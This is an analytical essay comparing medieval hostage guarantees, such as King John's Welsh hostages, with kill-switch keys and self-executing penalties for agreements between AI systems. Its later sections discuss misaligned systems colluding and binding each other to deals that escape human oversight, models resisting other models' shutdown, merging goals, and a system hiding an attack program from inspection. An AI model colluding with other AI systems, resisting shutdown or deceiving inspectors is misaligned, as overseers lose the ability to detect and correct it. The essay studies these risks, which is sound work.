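# Automatic penalties and discretionary hostage holders as guarantees for agreements between AI systems

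## Agreements without a court: hostages, holders and penalties

A guarantee is anything that makes a party worse off if it breaks an agreement. Medieval European rulers often used hostages as guarantees. In 1211 King John of England invaded Gwynedd, in north Wales. To make peace, its prince, Llywelyn ap Iorwerth, gave up a territory called the Four Cantreds, as Pierce records in *Llywelyn ap Iorwerth*, a 1959 entry in the Dictionary of Welsh Biography, and handed over hostages, including his son Gruffydd. In 1212 Llywelyn rose against the king and took the territory back. John then hanged Welsh hostages at Nottingham, twenty-eight in one account and thirty-two in another, according to The Magna Carta Project, a scholarly commentary on the charter of 1215.

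Both sides had reason to want the peace. John had come to Wales to destroy Llywelyn, so Llywelyn did well to keep the rest of Gwynedd. John avoided another campaign like the one earlier that year, when his army ran so short of food that it ate its horses. (The details come from the Chronicle of the Princes, a Welsh monastic annal that Woodbury quotes in *The Conquests of Llywelyn ap Iorwerth*.) But each man could do better still by breaking the peace while the other kept it, and nobody had authority over both of them to enforce it. Pope Innocent III came closest, but he was at odds with John and in 1212 released Llywelyn and two other princes from their oaths to the king.

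AI systems that made agreements with one another would be in the same position if no court could enforce its judgments against all of them. They might hold keys to each other's shutdown, much as John held Gruffydd. They might also install a device, as John could not, that imposes the penalty without anyone having to decide after the breach. Such a device seems to solve the problem of a holder who hesitates, but it would also remove the chance to hold back when the supposed breach turns out to be a mistake.

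### The giver, the holder and the hostage

In a treaty, a hostage is a person or asset that one party, the giver, places in the power of another, the holder, to secure the giver's promise. The giver values the hostage and loses if the hostage is harmed. The holder can impose the penalty.

Bennett and Weikert (2016), in *The State of Play*, warn against reading the modern sense of "hostage" into medieval sources, because hostage-taking today is a crisis that may turn violent, whereas the medieval arrangement was often a long-term social contract. Kosto, in *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012), likewise describes medieval hostages as given, not taken, though Llywelyn must have had little choice about giving his with an English army in Gwynedd. Bennett and Weikert also doubt that any single definition covers all the cases, since a ruler might keep hostages at court largely to show his dominance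 over the people they came from. This section needs only the narrow sense of a hostage given to guarantee an agreement.

Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* uses a sale of rice to show why a hostage can be better security than money. A buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels in a month at ten dollars a bushel. If someone else offers him rice at eight dollars before then, he saves $200 by refusing delivery, and the seller is left with rice that may spoil. A $300 deposit would protect the seller, because the buyer would lose more by refusing than he saves. But it would also give the seller a reason to cheat, since he could keep the $300 and sell the rice to someone else, even if the price had not changed. A deposit from the seller to the buyer would only move the temptation to the buyer. Friedman's solution is for the buyer to hand over his eldest son, who is precious to him and useless to the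 seller. The buyer then has a strong reason to pay, and the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy.

Historically, holders sometimes kept hostages they should have returned. The Magna Carta Project describes two complaints of this kind. Roger le Manaunt, an Essex landowner, gave his daughter to the soldier Falkes de Bréauté as security for a debt of 100 marks. In court in 1220, he claimed that he had stopped paying because Falkes had not returned her after he paid the first 25 marks. Two years earlier, the pope's legate in England complained that Prince Louis of France was holding men of the Cinque Ports, a group of English harbour towns, in violation of the peace terms, and that some had already died in his prison. Someone who gives a hostage has little reason to keep the promise without some assurance that doing so will bring the hostage home.

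Friedman's argument implies that if harming the hostage brings the holder nothing, even an honest holder has little reason to do it after a breach, and may have good reasons not to. The reluctance problem is that punishing often leaves the holder worse off, so the giver doubts the threat beforehand.

### Detecting, deciding, carrying out

To penalize a breach, somebody has to detect it, decide to punish it and carry out the punishment. Distinguishing these steps is useful because a guarantee can fail at any of them and different parties can be responsible for each.

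King John held the Welsh hostages, and it was up to him to detect a breach, judge who was at fault and decide whether to hang them. He could hardly miss the rising of 1212, in which Llywelyn took all but two of the new royal castles in Gwynedd within a couple of months. It is less clear whether Llywelyn was the one who had broken the peace. The Chronicle of the Princes attributes the revolt to injuries that the men from those castles were inflicting on him, and by that account the king's side had offended first. No independent judge could hear that argument, so the decision fell to John, who was also the party injured by the revolt.

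John also decided whether to punish, and he did not treat the hostages alike. Discretion here means the holder's freedom to choose, after a breach, whether to punish. John hanged some thirty hostages but not Llywelyn's son Gruffydd, who was still his prisoner in August 1213 and went free in the settlement of 1215, as Pierce notes in *Gruffydd ap Llywelyn (died 1244), prince*. Pierce doesn't explain why John let him live. Perhaps Gruffydd was worth more to John alive, since a dead hostage secures nothing further. The hangings did not restore the peace, and Llywelyn took the two remaining castles in 1213.

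Carrying out the penalty was the easy part while the hostages were in a royal castle, but it was harder when they were elsewhere. In November 1213 King John sent two hostages home to their father, the Northumbrian baron Robert de Muschamp. He had his sheriff take an oath from the sons that they would return to the king if their father proved disloyal. After that, the punishment depended on the sons returning to custody voluntarily.

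Other arrangements of the period took part of the process out of the holder's control, at least on paper. The barons' draft of 1215, in The Magna Carta Project's *Article 45*, required King John to return the Welsh hostages unless the charters he held entitled him to keep them. The archbishop, and anyone he chose to sit with him, would decide whether they did. The final text of Magna Carta dropped this exception and promised to surrender the hostages "at once", as The Magna Carta Project translates it.

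John also took written charters from his subjects. In one from January 1216, the baron Henry de Neville accepted that he would permanently forfeit all his land if he ever withdrew from the king's service. The charter reads almost like a program, because it sets out a condition and a penalty in advance and doesn't mention anyone deciding anything. But someone still had to seize the land. When Henry de la Pomeroy failed to deliver his son as a promised hostage in 1205, John had to order a sheriff to take de la Pomeroy's land, and he could have chosen not to. De Neville's charter made the threat more definite, but John kept the same discretion over whether to carry it out.

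A self-executing penalty, by contrast, takes effect when a stated condition is met, without a further decision to punish. Its trigger consists of that condition and the sensor or rule that tests for it. Suppose John and Llywelyn had been able to bury an explosive charge under Llywelyn's treasury, with a fuse that lit whenever more than a hundred armed men crossed a certain ford. The fuse would detect the crossing and the charge would do the damage. The two sides would have made the only decision in 1211, when they agreed on the ford and the number. In 1212 John would not need to act, and he could not intervene. The charge would go off whether the men were invading or travelling to a wedding.

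| Guarantee | Who detects a breach | Who decides to punish | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh hostages, 1211 | King John | King John | King John's men |
| Welsh hostages under the barons' draft of 1215 | The archbishop and his fellow judges | King John, if the judges let him keep the hostages | King John's men |
| Charter forfeiting land | King John | King John | A sheriff, on the king's order |
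| Fully automatic device | A sensor or rule | Nobody, once the device is armed | The device |

Mixed forms are possible too, such as a sensor that only reports to a holder, who then decides.

### When a guarantee deters

The arithmetic of deterrence is short. Write *G* for what the giver would gain by breaking the agreement, compared with keeping it, and *L* for what the giver would lose if the penalty fell. Write *p* for the chance that a breach brings the penalty down. A giver that weighs expected gains against expected losses keeps the agreement if

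*p* × *L* > *G*.

If breaking the agreement is worth 10 to the giver and the hostage is worth 50, the chance of punishment has to exceed 10/50, or 20 percent, to deter a breach. A holder who usually relents can therefore still deter one if the giver values the hostage enough.

The three steps determine *p*. Let *d* be the chance that the holder detects a breach, *q* the chance that it then decides to punish, and *c* the chance that the punishment is carried out, so that *p* = *d* × *q* × *c*. If the holder detects 90 percent of breaches and 95 percent of the punishments it decides on are carried out, it must decide to punish at least 24 of every 100 detected breaches to keep *p* above 20 percent. If the giver believes the holder would punish only 10 in 100, *p* drops to about 8.6 percent, and the hostage would have to be worth 117 to the giver instead of 50.

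The strength of the guarantee depends on how much danger the giver believes, before any breach, that the hostage would face. The Magna Carta Project suggests that people in John's England may have thought hostages were in more danger than they really were, because killing and maiming them was a real possibility in Wales, Ireland and Scotland, and that such fears would have suited anyone who held hostages. Holders can evidently have a harsher reputation than their conduct warrants, and the next section discusses how seldom they killed hostages.

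John also paid attention to *L*. A hostage the giver can spare is a weak guarantee, however ruthless the holder. John preferred eldest legitimate sons and checked that he had been sent the right people. A man of Anjou who owed him a son in 1201 had sent a nephew instead, and in 1216 John told an officer to make very sure that two hostages were the son and nephew they were supposed to be.

Friedman gives a pure example of this from Norse myth. The gods want to bind the wolf Fenrir, who will not submit to the fetter unless one of them puts a hand in his mouth as a pledge that they will release him. The god Tyr does so, the gods do not release the wolf, and he bites the hand off. There is never any doubt that he will, so *p* is close to 1, but the gods want him bound more than they want Tyr to keep his hand.

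The siege of Newbury in 1152 is harder to interpret. John Marshal, holding the castle against King Stephen in the English civil war, bargained for a few days' truce. He promised to surrender if no relief came and gave his young son William as a hostage, then used the time to bring in supplies and men. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshal answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen let William live. Friedman's first explanation is that Stephen, like the wolf, overestimated what the hostage was worth to the other side, which would make *L* the weak term. But he adds that Marshal might have behaved differently towards a king known to carry out threats after they had stopped being useful, which suggests that *q* was the weak term. Marshal's boast fits either explanation, since he could also have made it because he was sure Stephen would not kill the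 boy. A breach shows only that the giver thought the product of *L* and *q* too small, not which factor was to blame. The remedies differ, because a more precious hostage raises *L*, while taking the decision away from the holder raises *q* without changing *L*.

### AI systems with no authority in common

The same problem could arise among AI systems in what Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, calls a multipolar scenario, where no system has a decisive advantage and no outside rule of law binds them all. She notes that many theorists of international relations trace war between states to the lack of reliable ways to commit to peace, and that AI systems might or might not inherit this difficulty. They could escape it if they could read each other's intentions directly, but Leskelä doubts that systems built by present methods would be transparent enough. If they are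 not, they could instead make their promises believable by putting something valuable at stake. She points out that the ability to make commitments could spare everyone the harm of conflict by allowing stable agreements, but that it also makes threats more effective. Some of the systems may also be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. One hope for controlling such systems is that they will not trust each other, because a system that expects betrayal may report a rival's plot rather than join it. People cannot count on that rivalry if misaligned systems can guarantee their agreements with each other.

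A kill-switch key is a secret that lets whoever has it stop or destroy an AI system or the computers it runs on. It can serve as a hostage only if the system loses something it values when someone shuts it down. The comparison with Gruffydd depends on this assumption. If a system is indifferent to its own shutdown, *L* is zero, and the threat will not deter it at any value of *p*.

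## Why hostage holders seldom punished

Medieval hostage givers broke their promises far more often than holders killed hostages. The publisher's summary of Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* describes violations of agreements as common and executions of hostages as "a rarity". According to Bachrach's (2017) review of *Medieval Hostageship c. 700–c. 1500*, the historian Matthew Bennett came to a similar view from twelfth-century chronicles and poems, and found that the pattern held even in wars between Christians and Muslims. King John's hangings of 1212 were therefore unusual, since most holders had the same power over their hostages and did not use it.

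### Counting the executions

It is harder to say how rare the killings were. *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times*, a history blog post (Beach Combing, 2012), credits Kosto with finding "only about thirty cases from 1500 where hostages had been killed". The thirty must be episodes, because John's hangings at Nottingham alone killed about thirty people. The 1500 is probably a number of cases, because the post is about medieval killings and the Middle Ages ended around the year 1500. That total would be believable, since Olsson's *Hostages of the Northmen* reports that Kosto reviewed 325 hostage cases from the years 500 to 1000, and much fuller records survive from later reigns such as John's.

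On that reading, holders killed hostages in about 2 percent of cases. There is good evidence that executions were rare, but the 2 percent figure is unconfirmed. It comes from a blogger's paraphrase, in a post that also has Richard III killing the hostages of Acre in 1199, although Richard I killed them in 1191. The post cites page 40 of Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, but the book's appendix on executions begins on page 49. Neither Bachrach nor the publisher's summary gives a count.

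Deterrence depends on *p*, the chance that a breach leads to the penalty, and therefore on the share of breaches that ended in a killing. The 2 percent figure, even if reliable, would be the share of all hostage agreements that ended in one. If givers broke one agreement in ten, a killing followed one breach in five, which is about the rate needed to deter a giver whose hostage is worth five times what he would gain by a breach. If givers broke half their agreements, a killing followed only one breach in 25, and the hostage would have to be worth more than 25 times the gain. Breaches described as "common" could have occurred at either rate.

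The surviving records could also overstate or understate how often hostages were harmed. Ancient writers seem to have left out the ordinary cases. *Conclusion*, a chapter on Greek and Roman hostages from Harvard's Center for Hellenic Studies, notes that no explicit example survives of hostages going home as the original agreement provided, although this must have happened often. If medieval chroniclers had the same habit, killings are overrepresented among the known cases. But Bennett and Weikert point out that a single mention is sometimes the only trace of a hostage, so some may have died in custody unrecorded.

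### What a holder lost by killing

A dead hostage gives the holder no further leverage. After a breach the holder usually still wants something from the giver, such as a castle, a payment or a new promise, and a living hostage can help to get it. Killing a hostage could also mean losing money, because captives could be sold or ransomed. In 1449 the English commander at Rouen gave the French king eight hostages and then failed to carry out the terms of his surrender. Bachrach explains that the French made the eight prisoners of war, a status that protected their lives. Bennett and Weikert add that investors bought these captives in the hope of profiting from their ransoms.

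Killing a hostage also invited retaliation. Olsson writes that two-sided exchanges of hostages appear to have been far more common than one-sided giving. In a two-sided exchange, a holder who killed a hostage still had his own people in the hands of the victim's family or allies. A giver who held no hostages in return might still have an army, and the killing would remove one of his reasons not to use it.

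Other people might condemn the holder too. Annette Parks argued in a conference paper, summarised in *Session 3*, that medieval contemporaries looked harshly on the mistreatment of hostages, especially women and children. A king needed the cooperation of barons who had children of their own, some already in his custody. Fear of condemnation would have deterred a ruler less if he could present killing a hostage as justified by the breach, so it probably protected a small child better than a grown man who had fought against him.

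A holder could also become attached to a hostage. Beach Combing compares ancient and medieval hostages to foster children, because many grew up and were educated in the holder's household. The best-known story of this kind is King Stephen's treatment of William Marshal in 1152. After William's father used the truce to resupply Newbury castle, the king's men proposed to hang the boy. On the way to the gallows William, who was about five, asked one of the lords if he could play with his javelin. Stephen picked the boy up and took him back to the camp, and later the two were playing at knights with plant stalks in the king's tent.

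These details come from the *History of William Marshal*, a verse biography that William's eldest son commissioned in the 1220s, some seventy years after the siege. Henry of Huntingdon, a chronicler writing at the time, confirms that Stephen besieged Newbury, and William certainly survived, since he later governed England as regent. The javelin, the game and his father's boast about the hammer and anvil depend on the account of William's family, who had good reason to make the boy charming and the father fearless. Beach Combing tells an almost identical story about the Italian countess Caterina Sforza, who told enemies holding her children that she could make more. Storytellers may have included the boast because it was a good line, whether or not William's father said it. The story is therefore better evidence of what readers in the 1220s found believable in a king than of what Stephen thought.

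### Reasoning back from the breach

Stephen's decision to spare William can be explained without assuming he was attached to the boy. The castle already had fresh men and supplies, and hanging William would not have removed them. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people commonly threaten to do things they would rather not do if the occasion arose. The other side therefore has to ask what the person making the threat will want then.

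The German economist Reinhard Selten turned this question into a formal test in 1965. A set of plans passes only if each player would still want to follow its plan from every point the game could reach, including points the plans are meant to prevent. Game theorists call such a set of plans a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In a simple game, one can find it by starting with the last decision and working backwards.

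In the hostage case, the holder decides last. Suppose a breach is worth 10 to the giver, the hostage is worth 50 to him, and the holder would lose 3 in ransom and new enemies by killing the hostage. After a breach, the holder spares the hostage to avoid that loss. The giver foresees this, breaks the agreement and gains 10. The result would be the same if the hostage were worth 500 to the giver, because *p*, the probability of punishment, is zero and the holder's choice doesn't depend on what the giver would suffer. A more valuable hostage strengthens a threat only if there is some chance that the holder will carry it out.

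Now suppose the holder is angry enough that killing the hostage would be worth 2 to it. The threat is now credible, but the giver would pay up to 50 to prevent the killing and the holder would accept anything above 2, so any payment in between leaves both better off. Such renegotiation replaces the agreed penalty with a settlement. If the two sides divide the gain of 48 equally, the giver pays 26, which is more than the 10 he made from the breach, so he would have done better to keep his promise. If he bargains harder and pays only 5, he comes out 5 ahead. However severe the agreed penalty, the guarantee deters a breach only if the giver expects to pay more in the settlement than he gains from the breach.

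A giver might settle without paying money, by returning a captured castle, swearing a new oath or sending another hostage. The holder can also wait, because keeping the hostage preserves the threat while the two sides bargain. However, Bennett and Weikert note that high-ranking hostages were expensive to keep. An impatient or poor holder may have to accept a worse settlement.

Before the agreement, both sides would prefer that the holder be unable to renegotiate, at least if they both want the agreement to hold, but after a breach they would both prefer that it could. A threat that the holder can withdraw after a breach is hard to believe in advance. Schelling was largely interested in how people try to limit their own later choices.

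### Why John hanged his hostages

King John faced the same choice in 1212 but hanged his hostages. The hangings are better attested than the story about William. They appear in two accounts that give different numbers of victims. The lower number comes from Roger of Wendover, a monk of St Albans who disliked the king and wrote after his death.

One difference is that John had many other hostages. Christian Ispir, in work that Bachrach summarises, shows that John demanded hostages to secure payments, loyal service and treaties with the Welsh and the Scots. If John had let the Welsh revolt go unpunished, everyone else who had given him a son might have concluded that they could safely break their agreements. He could therefore lose less by killing one group of hostages than he gained by making the others believe his threats. Stephen's other enemies were also watching him, but he already had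 a reputation for leniency, and hanging one five-year-old might not have changed it.

Backward reasoning implies, oddly, that reputations of this sort are not worth building. In 1978 Selten described a chain store with branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens and the chain shares the market, they earn 2 each. If the chain starts a price war, both earn nothing. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share. The rival in the nineteenth town knows this, and so knows that a price war there would deter nobody. The same argument runs back to the first town, so the chain should never fight, even though a few early price wars look like a sensible way to frighten off the remaining rivals.

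Selten called this a paradox and admitted that in the chain's place he would fight anyway. In 1982 two pairs of economists (Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts) showed why that can be reasonable. If the rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, a chain that doesn't enjoy them can profit by starting some, because this keeps the rivals unsure. John's subjects had reason for similar doubts about him. Bennett and Weikert mention Ispir's examples of people whom John kept in prison until they died.

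John also had less to lose than usual by killing Welsh hostages. The Welsh and the English were already killing each other's prisoners, and in 1212 the Welsh beheaded everyone they took in one English castle, according to the Greek news outlet Protothema. John could hardly have made the Welsh much more hostile, and his English barons may have objected less to the hanging of Welsh boys than they would have to the hanging of their own sons. He also kept some of his leverage by sparing Gruffydd.

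It is hard to show that the hangings made anyone more obedient to John. In Wendover's account, John hanged the boys before dinner and then received letters at the table warning him of a plot among his barons. Wendover may have changed the timing to improve the story. But John did call off his campaign in Wales, and two of the suspected barons fled the country. John responded by demanding more hostages from the nobles he distrusted. Killing hostages can show that a holder is ruthless, but it can also persuade others who have given him hostages that they would be safer without him.

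### Whether rare killing meant weak guarantees

The rarity of executions does not necessarily mean that hostages were poor security, because a holder rarely has to carry out a threat that works. If every giver had believed that a breach meant death, there might have been no breaches and no executions. But breaches were common, and in those cases the threat had failed to deter, so deterrence cannot be the whole explanation for why executions were rare.

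Broken agreements are not a fair sample of all agreements. Imagine a hundred agreements, half with ruthless holders who always kill their hostages after a breach and half with mild holders who never do, and suppose the givers can tell which is which. The fifty givers who face ruthless holders keep their promises, and the other fifty break theirs whenever they gain by it. A historian would find dozens of breaches and no executions, although the hostages had secured half of the agreements. Real cases cannot have divided so neatly, since some holders did kill hostages. But the way holders acted after a breach may still be a poor guide to what other holders would have done if the agreements they guaranteed had been broken.

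Holders could also punish hostages without killing them. In 1014, after the English leaders recalled their exiled king, the Danish prince Cnut cut off the hands, noses and ears of the hostages his father Swein had taken from those leaders. Bachrach reports Alice Hicklin's view that Cnut meant the hostages to survive as a visible reminder of English faithlessness. If so, they were still useful to him after the breach. Such mutilation was rare too. Milder penalties included fines, imprisonment and loss of honour. Ryan Lavelle, whose work on early medieval England Bennett and Weikert discuss, thinks loss of honour may have been a greater threat to hostages than physical attack.

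These milder penalties can provide most of the deterrence, and a count of executions would miss them. Suppose a giver would gain 10 by a breach and lose 50 if his hostage died. A 2 percent chance of death is an expected loss of only 1. A 70 percent chance that the holder will keep the hostage for several more years, which the giver would regard as a loss of 15, adds 10.5. The total of 11.5 is enough to deter him, since it exceeds his gain of 10. The threat of continued custody is believable because the holder need only do nothing and keeps the hostage as leverage.

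The count may also include people who were never meant mainly as security. In 1209 William, king of Scots, handed over his daughters Margaret and Isabella to King John. Kosto regards them as hostages, but Bachrach notes that Gwen Seabourne doubts this was the purpose. Medieval writers also disagreed, and some described the sisters as wards awaiting marriage. Their presence at court displayed John's superiority over the Scottish king. Neither wardship nor display required a believable threat to kill them. If many of the 1,500 or so cases were like this, the 2 percent figure is weaker evidence of how holders treated hostages who did guarantee a promise.

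The evidence indicates that the threat to kill was often doubtful, that many givers took the risk, and that the guarantee probably drew much of its strength from custody, ransom and the connections between the families. It does not show that hostages were strong security. That would require knowing how often givers broke similar promises when they had given no hostage, which cannot be learned from a list of executions.

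### Harm without a breach

A holder can fail in the opposite way by keeping, exploiting or harming the hostage although the giver has kept his promise. This weakens the guarantee too. Let *f* be the chance that a giver who keeps his word loses the hostage anyway. Keeping the promise then costs him *f* × *L* on average, while breaking it brings him *G* and costs him *p* × *L*. He keeps it only if

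(*p* − *f*) × *L* > *G*.

If the giver would gain 10 by breaking the agreement and its hostage is worth 50, a 30 percent chance of punishment is enough to deter it when the holder never abuses its position, because the expected loss is 15. If the giver has a 15 percent chance of losing the hostage even when it keeps the agreement, breaking it adds only 7.5 to the expected loss, so the giver breaks it. A holder that harms hostages without cause can therefore be as poor a guarantor as one that is reluctant to punish. King John had this problem with his barons, whose heirs he took as hostages and, in Ispir's description, kept in uncertainty. When the barons drew up the clause of Magna Carta meant to hold John to his word, they set up a council of twenty-five barons and asked for no hostages, as Bennett and Weikert point out.

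The American economist Oliver Williamson's 1983 article *Credible Commitments* examines the choice of hostage. In it, a supplier builds special equipment to serve one buyer, who may later cancel the order. To reassure the supplier, the buyer puts up a hostage that it loses if it cancels. The hostage is worth *h* to the buyer and α*h* to the supplier, where α is between 0 and 1. If the hostage is cash, α is 1, and the supplier is tempted to provoke a cancellation, like the seller who holds the deposit in Friedman's rice sale. If α is 0, as with the eldest son in that sale, the supplier gains nothing by taking the hostage, but it also gets no compensation if the buyer chooses to cancel.

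Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage. Williamson wrote that the king should send the ugly one because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. The king would suffer just as much if he lost her, so she deters him equally well.

A low α also makes the holder less reluctant to punish. A holder who can marry a hostage off, ransom her or show her at court will be reluctant to send her home, and for the same reasons reluctant to harm her after a breach. Choosing a hostage with no such uses reduces both problems without eliminating them, because the holder has leverage for as long as the giver wants her back. The holder could demand a second payment for her return even after the giver has done everything he promised.

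Here the holder's reluctance protects the giver. If killing the hostage would leave the holder 3 worse off, the giver can refuse the second payment for the same reason he could have broken the agreement, which is that the holder would rather not kill her. A holder who kills without hesitation is a more convincing guarantor but also a more dangerous extortionist. The giver needs a holder who is certain to punish a breach and certain not to punish anything else, but a fearsome reputation is evidence only that the holder will punish a breach.

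Exchanging hostages lets each side retaliate if the other is abusive. But each side can also retaliate for a deserved punishment, so an exchange may make both holders more reluctant to punish. Hostages can also be held somewhere else. In 173 BC creditors and debtors in Aetolia, a region of Greece, tried to settle their conflict by placing hostages from both groups at Corinth, according to *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*. Neither group then directly controlled the other's people.

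This arrangement helps only if the new custodian has no use for the hostages. In medieval Livonia, on the Baltic coast, the pope ordered the people of Riga to hand over local hostages to his vice-legate Baudouin. *The Lives of Hostages and Their Influence on the Conversion and Acculturation of Livonia* explains that Baudouin was to deal with them as the state of the land, the spread of the faith and the honour of the church required, so he too had a use for them.

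## Whether an AI holder would be reluctant to punish

An AI system that held another system's kill-switch key would have to decide, after a breach, whether to use it. Some of the reasons medieval holders hesitated were peculiar to people, such as fondness for a hostage or horror at killing a child. An AI holder might have no such feelings and might not answer to anyone who had them. If nothing else made AI holders reluctant to punish, AI systems could exchange keys and would have little use for automatic penalties.

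### Which causes carry over

The remaining causes come from the holder's situation, so they would affect any holder that weighs gains against losses. Suppose system B promises system A half of a factory's output, gives A its key as security, and then keeps all the output. A wants the goods and may never get them if it destroys B. B could also retaliate if it has copies that the key does not reach, or if it holds a key to A. And B can offer to deliver the goods if A leaves it running. Two systems that exchange messages in milliseconds could settle much faster than a king and a rebel, so renegotiation may weaken threats between AI systems even more than it did between people.

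An AI holder might have less reason to worry about losing leverage than John, who could not revive a hanged hostage, because an engineer can often restart a stopped program from a stored copy. If the key only suspends B, A can impose the penalty and still have something to bargain with. This makes A's threat easier to believe, although B has less to lose.

A holder may also punish to impress others, as John probably did in 1212. AI systems could have less reason to do so. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that AI agents may lack a stable reputation, because people can start and terminate them at will. A holder that might soon operate under a new name gains little from looking ruthless.

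AI holders may have something like human scruples, since language models learn from human writing and their developers train them to avoid causing harm. Researchers have reported language models acting to prevent the shutdown of other models, but it is unclear how far this behaviour would carry over to a system guarding its own agreement.

### Language models that can pay to punish

Experiments give some indirect evidence of how AI holders might behave. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had language models play a public goods game. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a pool that benefits everyone. It also chooses whether to join a group whose members can sanction each other. Members get another 20 tokens and can spend one to take three from another member. But an agent that punishes a free-rider bears the whole cost while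 everyone shares the benefit, so each has an incentive to leave the punishing to others.

Traditional models contributed between 69 and 94 percent of their tokens, according to a summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed 27 to 63 percent, and their written reasoning included explicit arguments for free-riding. These figures do not measure how often the models punished, but an agent that finds reasons not to contribute could also find reasons not to carry out a punishment that would leave it worse off.

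*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models with people. When players could punish each other, people's contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens, while the models' fell slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens depending on the size of the model. The models also showed almost no sign of retaliating, since the punishment a model received in one round barely correlated with what it dealt out in the next. That would reassure a holder who feared revenge, but the option to punish did not deter the models. They may have punished too little, chosen the wrong targets, or ignored the punishment they received.

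Findings conflict on how harshly models treat a partner that lets them down. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) cites evidence that GPT-4 often penalised minor mistakes severely, while *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that earlier models were unusually forgiving in a repeated game. The stakes in all these games are small numbers of tokens, so the results reveal little about how a holder would decide whether to destroy its counterpart. But they give no reason to assume that an AI holder would punish reliably. The strategic causes of reluctance also apply to AI holders, so there is a problem for automatic penalties to solve, unless AI systems can make binding promises without any penalty.

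### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described one way to do this in 2004. His setting applies to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

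Now suppose that each player submits a program to choose for it, and that each program can read the other before choosing. Both players submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and the players get 3 each. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other program finds no match and also defects, so that player gets 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program while the other's stays the same, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

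The programs carry out the threat to defect without any further decision by the players, so the arrangement has no hostage and no holder who might be reluctant to punish. But somebody has to run the submitted programs and no others. The rules of the game guarantee this, whereas a real AI system could show its partner one program and then act on another.

Tennenholtz's program is also brittle. It fails to recognise a program that behaves identically but is written differently, as Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more flexible rule found by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem,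 a result in logic, implies that two FairBots can each find the proof they need instead of waiting on each other forever, so they cooperate even if their code is in different programming languages.

Such proofs are hard to find outside a specially designed mathematical language. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which ordinary programs received each other's code. Analyzing the code worked so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random. A program can instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed having each program occasionally cooperate without simulating its opponent, so that the chain of simulations ends.

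Language models have made it more practical to analyse another player's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that made some of their choices at random.

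The researchers then had agents write programs to play against each other, with each agent seeing its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Agents told to deceive tried more tricks but did not score much better than their opponents. In a simulation where higher-scoring types of agent became more common, a population of either cooperators or deceivers could last in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so being able to read code evidently does not guarantee honesty.

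Glass replaced programs with short strategies in plain English. In each round, one player reads the other's strategy and either splits a sum equally or takes it all. A language model decides which choice that player's own strategy implies. Of nine strategies, sharing with anyone who would share in return scored highest, with 59.1 points, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Two other language models matched more than 96 percent of the first model's decisions.

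One strategy took the money both from players who always take and from players who share with them, and it came a close second. Punishing them did not directly lose it any money, because a player in this game punishes another by keeping the whole sum. The strategy is like the seller in Friedman's rice sale, who profits by keeping the deposit. Glass's results support the idea that readable strategies can make cooperation profitable, but they do not test whether a holder will punish when doing so leaves it worse off.

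### Merging goals

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggests a more radical solution in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). He argues that AI systems could merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores by which they rank outcomes. Suppose A wants telescopes and B wants forests. They could build a successor that gives telescopes a weight of 60 percent and forests 40 percent, to reflect their bargaining positions, and hand it everything they own. Neither could then break the agreement, because they would no longer control anything.

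The handover is the risky part, because B could keep some of its resources after A has given up all of its own. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement suggests that two superintelligent systems could supervise the construction of a third and transfer power to it in small steps. Each would risk only a little at a time, though both would still have to check that the new system had the goals they agreed on.

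The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that advanced machines would keep the peace among themselves through the same laws that protected human property. Dai replies that systems able to merge would not need those laws. He also argues that a system that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that does not. Human control could then put a system at a disadvantage, and developers would have a reason to abandon that control.

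### What inspection can miss

Leskelä gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems could read each other this well. Developers now produce capable systems mainly by training them in large and complex environments, with little understanding of how the resulting systems work. These systems may be as opaque to each other as human brains are to people, or even more opaque because they share no evolutionary history. Leskelä also points out that biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm but still mostly cannot explain its behaviour.

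Differences in ability make this worse. A stronger system might hide its intentions from a weaker one, and even systems of roughly equal ability may have different blind spots. A system might also change its surroundings before opening itself to inspection. Suppose B sets up a separate program to attack A next month, deletes its own record of doing so, and then invites A to inspect B. A would find only honest intentions in B, but the program would still attack.

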